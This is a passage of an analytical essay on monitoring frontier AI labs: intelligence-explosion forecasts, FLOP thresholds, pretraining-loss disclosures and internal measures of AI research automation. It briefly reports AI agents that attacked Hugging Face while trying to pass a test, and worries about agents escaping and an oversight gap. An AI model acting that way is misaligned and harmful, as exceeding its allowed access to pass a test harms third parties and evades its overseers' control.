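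- **Tasks that resist automation.** A few jobs that only people can do could hold up everything else. Theoretical work suggests that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome this, but nobody has good data on which jobs they would be.
- **Slow processes.** A large training run can take three months or more. This sits awkwardly with a ninth doubling that takes two weeks. Laboratories would have to make most of their gains by improving existing models or by shortening the runs a great deal.

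I put more weight on the direction of this argument than on its dates. Even a much weaker version would be a problem for governments, because they act slowly. California's governor vetoed the state's first bill on frontier AI, then signed a softer one the next year, which took effect the following January. The modelled acceleration would take about as long.

Such an explosion would also make any delay before release matter more. Internal models are roughly two months ahead of released ones, which at today's pace is less than half a doubling of software quality. At the end of the 17 months, the same lead would be about three doublings, so a government that watched only released models would be looking at systems several generations old. Companies also hold most of the information that could settle the argument, such as how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI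 systems. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to collect it before an explosion begins.

### Secret capability and power

*AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that a laboratory could gain a great deal of power without anyone noticing. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive workers a laboratory has. A company that automates their work can improve its models faster, use those models to improve the next ones, and widen its lead over competitors. It would then have more reason to keep its best model internal, so the public could see less evidence of its lead even as that lead grew.

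This could become a political problem as well as a commercial one. Chan and colleagues argue that courts, legislatures, competitors and foreign states can restrain a powerful actor only as long as that actor can't vastly out-think them. People with secret access to a much better model could use it to persuade key officials or to turn a small military lead into a decisive one. In the long run, automating the work of government would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be ruler needs.

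Nobody has shown that any of this has happened, and some facts count against it. Several laboratories have similar capabilities, and open models catch up within about a year. Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of technology could preserve the usual checks. The argument holds only if one company gets far ahead and stays there, which is most plausible if the intelligence-explosion argument is also right. It is therefore more a reason to think the stakes of that argument are higher than an independent argument.

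The cryptographic weaknesses are a small real example of secret capability. For some weeks or months, two companies and the US government knew of faults in widely used encryption that everyone else still trusted. Telling the government spread this knowledge only a little. The NSA gathers intelligence as well as protecting networks, so it could have its own uses for the faults. Early notice to one government can move a concentration of power without ending it, unless courts, legislators or allies can also see some of the information.

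### The case against early access

A sceptic can accept all these facts and still think that governments should focus on release. Most harm involves large numbers of users, and an internal model has few. The Hugging Face attack was alarming, but it injured nobody. The intruders reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face stopped them without help. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) mentions several lawsuits that link ChatGPT, a public product, to delusions, suicides and violent crimes. METR itself agrees that tests before release can prevent many harms, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks or to learn how to build weapons of mass destruction.

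This is a good argument about where to spend a small budget, but a weaker one for ignoring internal models, because past injury counts are a poor guide to rare and very large accidents. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and they attacked a company that could defend itself. Later agents may be more capable and attack a target less able to defend itself. Testing before release also can't help with a model that nobody plans to release.

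The forecasts are also weak. Chan and colleagues give several reasons why r could be lower than estimated. Compute grew rapidly during the years the data come from, so some gains that look like better software may have needed more chips. The equations come from economics, where researchers have checked them against growth of a few per cent a year, and an explosion would be far outside that range. Taken literally, they predict infinite progress in a finite time if nothing else intervenes. But r could also be higher, since most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. A superhuman programmer would still have to wait for laboratory experiments, specialised materials and regulators before changing much outside computing.

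Supporters of monitoring usually reply that uncertainty is a reason to measure. I think they are right, but their argument supports only measurement. Knowing how experiments scale would help settle whether compute is a bottleneck, and collecting that figure is far less burdensome than restricting research. But no data available now can show how the equations behave at growth rates that have never occurred, so the forecasts are too uncertain to justify limits on research by themselves.

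The objection that worries me most is that a government that knows early may act too early. Internal models change a lot before release, and many are prototypes that lead nowhere. An official who sees a frightening result and does nothing risks blame if something goes wrong, while few people will notice if stepping in delays a medical discovery by two years. Chan and colleagues mention the harm of delayed progress, and warn that badly designed powers could let a government slow every company except a favourite. The economic stakes are also large. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that AI investment may reach 2.5 per cent of US output next year, and that AI shares fell in September 2026 after laboratory leaders merely called for slower development. The Trump administration took office preferring to leave the industry alone, and cancelled a 2023 order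 that had required frontier developers to share safety test information with the government (Fortune, 2026).

A law can give a government the right to know about a model without the power to intervene, though. In the cryptography case, the government publicly responded by telling people to replace their encryption, and the companies' statement mentions no order to stop their research. Martin describes the laboratories as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might slow down but fears that the others would take advantage. Reliable information about rivals' work could make a voluntary slowdown easier, while a government that had no information until a disaster would probably resort to cruder measures.

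Reporting may also punish the companies that look hardest for problems. California's complaint uses the number of incidents that OpenAI gave to investigators. A competitor that kept poorer records would have had fewer to report. METR's investigators had the same worry and say it influenced some of their decisions about wording and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, and setting a minimum standard for risk assessments so that no company benefits from skipping them. Anonymous reports would protect honest companies but make it harder for a government to identify a laboratory whose agents are about to escape.

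## What can outsiders work out about algorithmic progress?

The speed of any intelligence explosion would depend on how fast laboratories improve their methods, and they rarely publish that rate. Outside researchers have estimated it from models whose developers disclosed enough detail. The estimates are reasonable up to about 2023 but become less reliable towards the present, because the developers of the best models no longer disclose the information needed for the estimates.

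### Estimating efficiency from published models

To estimate algorithmic progress, an analyst needs each model's date, its training compute, and its score on a test that researchers have also run on many other models. The analyst fits an equation in which performance depends on both compute and date. If two models do equally well and the later one used a quarter of the compute, the analyst attributes the difference to better methods. With data on a few hundred models, the equation gives an average rate at which the compute needed for a given result falls.

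Analysts can then put models from different years on one scale, *effective compute*. This is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date:

C_eff = C × 2^(t/h)

C is the physical compute, t is the time since the reference date, and h is the time it takes for the compute needed for a given result to halve. If h is eight months, a training run of 10^25 FLOP two years after the reference date has an effective compute of 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The model should be about as good as one trained with eight times as much compute using the methods of the reference date.

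*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, is still the usual baseline. It uses more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 that measure how well models predict the next word in standard collections of English text. The compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. Growth in compute still contributed more to performance over the period than better methods did. Part of the uncertainty is hard to avoid because the newest models are usually also the largest, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

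In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which innovations had produced the algorithmic improvement between 2012 and 2023, which Ho and colleagues had estimated at about 22,000 times. They tested well-known innovations on small models, with and without each one, and could explain less than a factor of 10. Judging by the published literature, they estimated that innovations they had not tested added less than another factor of 10. Together these explain an improvement of less than 100 times, which leaves most of the estimated gain unexplained.

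Gundlach and colleagues found much of the algorithmic progress by training models at several sizes. They mainly compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design that processes text one fragment at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, so experiments on small models had understated it. Extrapolating to the largest runs, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

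Algorithmic progress therefore has no single rate that applies to everyone, because the same invention can help a laboratory with a huge data centre a great deal and a university group very little. The eight-month average is also a poor guide to the next few years. If one change of design produced most of a decade's progress, the next such change could come in any year, and an outsider fitting a smooth curve would notice it late.

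Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found slower progress at small scale and a different source for it. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of the two. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. Together, that is about a 44-fold gain in six years, which means the compute needed for the same performance halved roughly every 13 months. Their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of what the largest runs now take, and they scored the models on fairly easy tests. Still, the result suggests that progress is hard to follow through research papers, since companies seldom describe their training data in detail.

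Scale also matters to the intelligence-explosion argument. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a design saves 10 per cent at 10^20 FLOP and makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. An analyst who compares old and new methods only at today's scale will credit the whole gain to research, although it also needed the extra compute. If compute stopped growing, progress would be slower than the analyst expected. Davidson thinks the distortion is small in laboratories' own figures, because they probably compare each method with one from a few months earlier. But that is a guess about internal practice, and he asks the companies to publish the data that would settle it.

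### A single score for capability

Predicting the next word is a narrow test that misses gains from post-training. Epoch AI therefore combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even when they were tested on different sets of benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, used it to estimate algorithmic progress and found rates somewhat higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

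The index is imprecise for older models. It correctly ranks Chinchilla, at about 111, above Gopher, at about 104, and the two models used roughly the same compute. But their error ranges, 90 to 116 and 82 to 110, overlap so much that an analyst with only these scores could not be confident that DeepMind had improved anything.

From April 2024 the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast as it had over the previous two years, according to Epoch AI. METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete began rising 40 per cent faster in October 2024. At about the same time, reasoning models appeared and laboratories began to rely more on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no speed-up on one other measure, WeirdML V2, a set of programming tasks in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Laboratories had not been training for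 those conditions, so the acceleration may have been strongest in the skills they were working on.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on measuring AI, is more sceptical. It compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. The essay also argues that people design benchmarks around the models of the day, so two measures could speed up together because they share a flaw. This is a serious objection to reading the slope of the index as a speed, but it matters less for ranking models or comparing two laboratories over the same months.

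*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's comment thread running since 2024, splits the index by company. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Many people attributed the later change to AI systems helping with research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic just started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. Both explanations fit the public scores, and they have very different implications for a government worried about research automation.

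### What happens to a threshold fixed in FLOP

Several AI laws decide which models to cover by how much compute went into training them. Algorithmic progress erodes such a threshold. Suppose a capability first takes 10^26 FLOP. After two years at Ho and colleagues' central rate, the compute needed has halved three times:

10^26 / 2^3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

A law with a threshold of 10^26 would cover the first model but not the second, although both can do the same things. The size of the effect depends heavily on the halving time. In the table, 5 and 14 months are the ends of Ho and colleagues' range, and 4.5 months is the rate Chan and colleagues used in their calculation of an intelligence explosion.

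| Halving time | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 15 months |
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 17 months |
| 8 months | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 27 months |
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 47 months |

A fixed threshold still works for finding the leaders. The richest laboratories use efficiency gains to build better models, so their largest training runs stay well above the threshold. Companies further behind can match last year's best models with a run small enough to fall outside the law. This matters little if the law is meant to watch whoever is furthest ahead, but a lot if it is meant to cover every model that could, say, help someone make a pathogen.

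One fix is to lower the threshold every year, but this would bring in more and more developers whose models are unremarkable. A legislature could instead define the threshold in effective compute, but it would then need a current figure for the efficiency gain, which the laboratories know best. Given Gundlach and colleagues' result, a gain measured on the largest runs may also be much smaller for a company training at a tenth of the scale.

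### Chips, power, staff and prices

Since developers stopped disclosing training compute, analysts have had to estimate it from hardware. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the fraction of that speed achieved during training, and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP if they ran at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days. If the laboratory used only half the chips, the true figure is half as large, and the analyst will have understated the model's efficiency by a factor of two, which is equivalent to eight months of algorithmic progress at the usual rate.

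Chip purchases are a fair guide to how much computing the industry as a whole can do, but they are less useful for a single laboratory. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reports its revenue but doesn't publish who runs what on its products. Many laboratories rent their chips from cloud companies, while Google designs its own. Data-centre power gives early warning, since planning applications, grid connections and construction are visible long before the first chip arrives. It also sets an upper limit on how much computing a site can do. Both signals help an analyst estimate compute, which is needed before estimating algorithmic progress from a model's performance, but they don't reveal a laboratory's methods.

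Hiring shows a company's priorities. A laboratory that recruits chip designers or specialists in training data probably plans to work in those areas, but job advertisements appear before the work starts, and nobody announces whether the work succeeded. Headcount will also become a worse measure of research effort as AI systems do more of the research.

Prices look more promising, because a company that can run a model more cheaply can also sell it more cheaply. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. That is far faster than any estimate of gains in training efficiency, and the wide range suggests that many things affect prices. A company may have shrunk the model, bought better chips, accepted a lower margin or decided to lose money for a year to win customers. Outsiders also can't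 use prices to track models that aren't for sale.

Released models are the best of these signals, since anyone can test them, but they arrive late. They also show only the combined effect of compute, pretraining, data and post-training, and an analyst cannot separate the contributions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues consider a similar problem in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), published by RAND, an American policy research institute. They recommend following several imperfect indicators at once, but think that outsiders inferring the automation of AI research from indirect signals would get results "far less reliable" than the laboratories' own monitoring. The same probably applies to algorithmic progress, where the most informative evidence is a comparison of two training runs that only the laboratory has seen.

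### Laboratories abroad

No American or British reporting law can make a laboratory in China open its records. Outside governments rely on publications, released models and intelligence work to learn about algorithmic progress there.

Outsiders can learn a lot from what laboratories publish. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gave the number of parameters used at each step (37 billion) and the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens). By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the product of these two numbers, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. An updated V3 from March 2025 scores 136.5 on Epoch AI's index, and the Llama model scores 127.7. DeepSeek therefore achieved a higher score with less than a tenth of the pretraining compute, though improved post-training explains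 some of the difference in scores.

DeepSeek also reported that the training run cost about $5.6 million, and said this excluded earlier research and experiments. Outsiders therefore learned how efficient the method was but not what it had cost to find. Investors took about a month to react even to what the report disclosed. In late January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day as they reconsidered how many chips AI would need.

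A government can download an open-weight model and measure how well it predicts a private collection of text, without relying on the developer's own account. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) reports this measurement for 19 reasoning models with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, using web pages, code and other text written after the models' training data ended. Outsiders can't normally repeat this with the closed models of American companies, which sell access only to the finished product. In this one respect, a US agency can examine a Chinese laboratory's open-weight models more closely than American companies' closed ones.

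But the method stops working if the foreign laboratory stops releasing its models, and it never covers a model that the laboratory keeps for itself. Intelligence agencies can go further by intercepting messages, recruiting insiders or tracing smuggled chips. A better way to filter training data is much easier to hide from them than a large data centre, and an analyst who intercepted a description of it might not realise that it was important. People who know what the leading domestic laboratories have already tried would be better at judging such material, so monitoring those laboratories could improve intelligence on foreign ones. The agencies publish too little for outsiders to assess how well they do this today.

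### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Nobody outside the company could have produced these figures. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to adopt loss as a shared measure and eventually to agree on limits based partly on it. He acknowledged that OpenAI had hesitated to release them because they give competitors a clearer idea of where the company stands.

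Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The tester takes the logarithm of the probability given to the fragment that really came next, averages these over the whole text and reverses the sign:

L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(actual fragment)

A perfect predictor would score zero. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments of text, and the later model as someone choosing among 2.1.

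OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They plotted loss against release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model, and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other fits gave ratios from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

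Some of the doubts are about the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into fragments, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. OpenAI admits that its sample of code was small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that recent models do well because laboratories now train them more heavily on code. Ivanov's results count against this, at least for open models, since measuring loss on ordinary web text led to much the same conclusions. None of these problems seems large enough to produce a sevenfold change, but the exact ratio deserves little weight because there are so few models after February 2026.

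A bigger limitation is that loss covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which OpenAI's products improved enormously. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Among the open models Ivanov tested, capability at a constant loss rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, about half as fast as the best open models were improving overall. A government that followed loss alone could therefore have missed about half of the progress.

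Conversely, the capability indexes show no jump in early 2026 to match the one in loss. Techkoll reports that METR researchers suggested a possible reason on 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use a longer written answer, and improving that skill can raise test scores while barely changing loss. OpenAI's earlier models may have gained mostly in this way and its recent ones mostly through better prediction, so that overall capability rose steadily. If so, an outsider watching only test scores would have seen steady progress and missed the change in its source.

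The chart also does not separate better methods from more compute. Researchers usually describe the relation between the two with an equation of this form:

L = E + A / C^γ

C is training compute, E is the loss that would remain however much compute was used, and A and γ depend on the method. OpenAI can estimate these values from its own smaller runs and then work out how much of a fall in loss came from additional chips. Outsiders know each model's loss, L, but not C, A, γ or E, so they can't convert a fall in loss into the gain in algorithmic efficiency needed for the intelligence-explosion calculation or for updating a legal threshold.

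The cause of the acceleration is still uncertain. AI systems may have begun to speed up OpenAI's research. A commenter, gw (2026), suggests instead in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and used compute it had not previously been able to exploit. This explanation fits the flat stretch before 2026 and doesn't require AI to have sped up the research, so it is a sensible starting point. If it is right, the fall should slow once the backlog is gone, so another year of figures would be a good test.

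gw is right that an attentive outsider could have guessed from public remarks that something changed around March. The size of the change was another matter. Before the disclosure, people were still arguing about whether pretraining had stopped yielding much improvement, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's chart as evidence at last from a closed laboratory that it had not. The chart also included the internal model, which had a lower loss than anything OpenAI had released. Customers can't measure either fact for themselves, because they have no access to the base models or to OpenAI's private code.

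A laboratory could also make a model's loss look worse than its capability warrants. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, though it could be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but might have to read the training code and data to catch subtler versions. OpenAI had little reason to do this with figures it published voluntarily, but a company facing a legal limit would have more.

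Anthropic followed on 4 December with its own loss curve. The accompanying article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), notes that laboratories rarely share this kind of data. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies tested their models on different text, so the curves don't show which has the better base model.

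## Which measurements inside a laboratory show how fast it is moving?

A laboratory already has most of the information that outsiders have to guess. Its managers know how much compute each training run used, which ideas went into the next model and how much of the work AI agents did. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measurements that companies could take from this information. They are meant to provide better evidence than benchmarks, most of which test an AI system working alone on tidy programming tasks. A high benchmark score doesn't show how much the system speeds up a research team whose goals are vague and whose projects depend on one another.

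The 14 measurements cover how much of the research AI has taken over, how fast AI is improving, and the *oversight gap*, which is the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen or narrow this gap. Agents produce more code than people can read, and researchers who stop writing code may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. But agents also leave far more detailed records of their work than people do, and other AI systems can help check those records.

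The most direct measurement of speed on the list is how much the compute needed to reach a fixed score falls each year, which outsiders try to estimate from published models. A laboratory can calculate it from its own training runs, though it may have to train some extra models to get a good figure. Apart from pretraining loss, which Kaplan calls an excellent research tool, most of what OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed is about automation. More automation is a reason to expect faster progress, but a company could automate a great deal of its work without getting much faster.

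### Code and agent time

The best-known figure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that went into the company's codebase in May. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company counted lines that reached production and that its software could trace to Claude. Its leaders had publicly given a figure of 90 per cent or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, says the narrower figure had also passed 90 per cent by November.

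The share of code written by AI shows how quickly engineers changed their habits. It is a poor measure of a laboratory's speed, and it has nearly stopped being useful because it can't rise much further however good the models get. A writer at Redwood Research guessed that even with AI writing 90 per cent of the code, engineers might be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

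Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that coding is only part of an engineer's job. Suppose coding used to fill half of an engineer's week and AI makes it eight times as fast. The same work now takes 1/2 + 1/16, or about 0.56 of a week, so the engineer gets through it 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the engineer's speed unless AI also helped with the other half of the job. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic ran into it when human code review became a bottleneck for the growing volume of code.

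OpenAI has put more emphasis on how much its researchers use agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, compares how long agents run with how long people work. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, and by November for 5.7. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's use was worth more than $600 a day in August. A second OpenAI report under the same main title, published on 18 November, put it at $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers' use reached $23,000 a day.

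These figures measure effort, and agents can put in a lot of effort with little result. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in its research department, measured in fragments of text that the models wrote, was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025, but research plainly did not become 56 times as fast. A single project can also dominate the totals. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI used about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If every agent ran throughout, that project alone took 110,000 agent-workdays.

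Some routine records may be more informative. OpenAI found that its researchers were posting fewer questions in one of its main internal channels for technical help, and one support team stopped holding office hours because attendance had fallen. The company found no sign that people were asking elsewhere, so agents had probably taken over much of this troubleshooting. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had far more compute by then, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

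### How much of the research AI leads

On 17 September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader index covering all kinds of research work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company built it. Anthropic sampled its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and identified about 15,000 model development tasks in them. It arranged these into a hierarchy of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation.

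The ratings use a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), agents do large pieces of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the pieces together. At AL4 ("AI leads"), agents do most of the task from a high-level request, and people supervise, correct and approve. In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

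Much of this striking rise may be due to where the AL4 threshold is set. If many tasks were just below AL4 in the spring, a modest improvement in the models could have moved them all above it within months. Publishing the full distribution of ratings for each month would show whether this happened. The weighting of tasks also matters, because choosing what a laboratory will work on next year may be one task among thousands but could matter more than several hundred of the others. Because Claude rated its own work, an outsider would want people to repeat a sample of the ratings.

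A company-wide average of automation can also hide the project a government would most want to know about. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people could remain involved in most of a company's research while AI led every step of one project, such as making training code run faster. That project would already be a closed loop in which AI improves AI. They propose that companies report automation levels for each type of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every type.

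OpenAI used Epoch AI's related list of research tasks to sort the text its agents produced. In January, most of the text was for research and infrastructure code. By August, the agents were giving much more technical help and doing much more monitoring of experiments, but high-level planning still made up a tiny fraction of the text. This fits Anthropic's finding that people remain involved in every kind of work it measured. The small share of planning also points to a weakness that Chan and colleagues see in all such indexes. If setting the research direction is the last bottleneck, automating it could speed up progress enormously while barely changing the index.

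### Success on real tasks

Both companies also measure how often agents succeed at the work staff give them. Anthropic has a Claude model read records of coding sessions and count a success when the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. For the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to find the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirm a fix, work that would normally have taken a person two or three days.

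OpenAI sorts tasks by how long they would take a person. Its agents completed an estimated 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in March and 46 per cent in October. Results varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failing at 75 per cent of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

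According to OpenAI's September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. A company that counted those tasks as successes would report a much higher success rate than one that counted only unaided work. The report's analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which would overstate the agents' success rate if their failures are harder to recognise than their successes. That seems likely in research, where a wrong result can look right for months.

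Success rates are also hard to compare over time because staff decide what to delegate. As agents improve, people give them harder work, so a flat success rate can hide a big improvement. People also learn what agents are bad at and stop delegating those tasks, which raises the rate even if the agents haven't improved. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this problem, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

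A laboratory can avoid the problem by giving every model the same test. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. These numbers depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they can't be read as gains in real training, but they do allow a fair comparison between models. The drawback is that models eventually master any fixed test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

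Research judgement is harder still to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and had them suggest a next step. A Claude judge that could see how the session had ended rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been a good one, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time. A company could make its models look much stronger or weaker by choosing which set to report, so the change from one model to the next on the same set is more useful than a single score.

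### The fourfold estimate

Laboratories can also ask their staff how much AI helps. *Uplift* is how much more work people get done with AI help than without it. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated the uplift from Mythos Preview at about four times. In April, Redwood Research's post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that nobody outside the company could tell what this estimate meant, because Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey.

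Redwood Research distinguished four things that people might mean by uplift:

- how many times faster everyone would have to work, without AI, for the company to be equally productive;
- how many times larger the staff would have to be, without AI;
- how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI;
- the share of the work that AI does.

The answers can differ widely. Suppose a researcher has an agent build a charting tool that would have taken ten times as long to build by hand. Last week's work would have taken much longer without AI, but the researcher probably wouldn't have built the tool without it. Adding staff also helps less than speeding up existing staff, because people have to coordinate and some work has to happen in order.

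Redwood Research used the first meaning in its own estimate, which put the speed-up at about 1.55 times for all work and 1.75 times for research engineering, with low confidence in both. The post's author thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully put the speed-up closer to 1.5 than to 4. If it had truly been fourfold, the author would have cut a forecast for fully automated coding from about four years to 1.3.

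Anthropic's June essay explained the question more clearly. Respondents had compared their output with what they would have produced without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This comparison excludes some of the extra, low-value work, but each person still had to decide what counted as output. Anthropic said it expected the true uplift in March to be "somewhat lower" than four, because many respondents might not have thought through the biases in such an estimate.

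There is good reason to doubt people's estimates of their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced open-source programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. The tools were much weaker then and the programmers had less practice with them, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the size of the error is still a reason to be cautious about self-reported speed.

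METR had also examined an earlier Anthropic survey about a model called Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had cited that survey in a February 2026 risk report as evidence that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. In a review published in May, METR concluded that the survey was weak evidence because it had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, METR thought the company's argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly well before AI could do all of it.

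METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that its reviewers had also seen some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic had used one staff survey to reassure people, and many readers took the next as a sign of dramatic acceleration, but neither survey was strong enough to support the conclusion drawn from it.

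Even if the fourfold figure were right, Anthropic's models would not improve four times as fast, because progress also depends on compute for experiments and larger training runs. Redwood Research put this into a rough formula, where X is how many times faster people work:

speed-up in AI progress = 2/3 × X^0.55 + 1/3

The exponent, 0.55, is the weight of human work in research, and compute has the remaining 0.45. The two thirds is the share of AI progress that comes from better methods. The other third comes from larger training runs, which the formula treats as unaffected by AI help. The constants are guesses, and Redwood Research considered weights from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible. The table shows what its two estimates of X imply across that range.

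| How much faster people work | Speed-up in progress, weight 0.3 | Weight 0.55 | Weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

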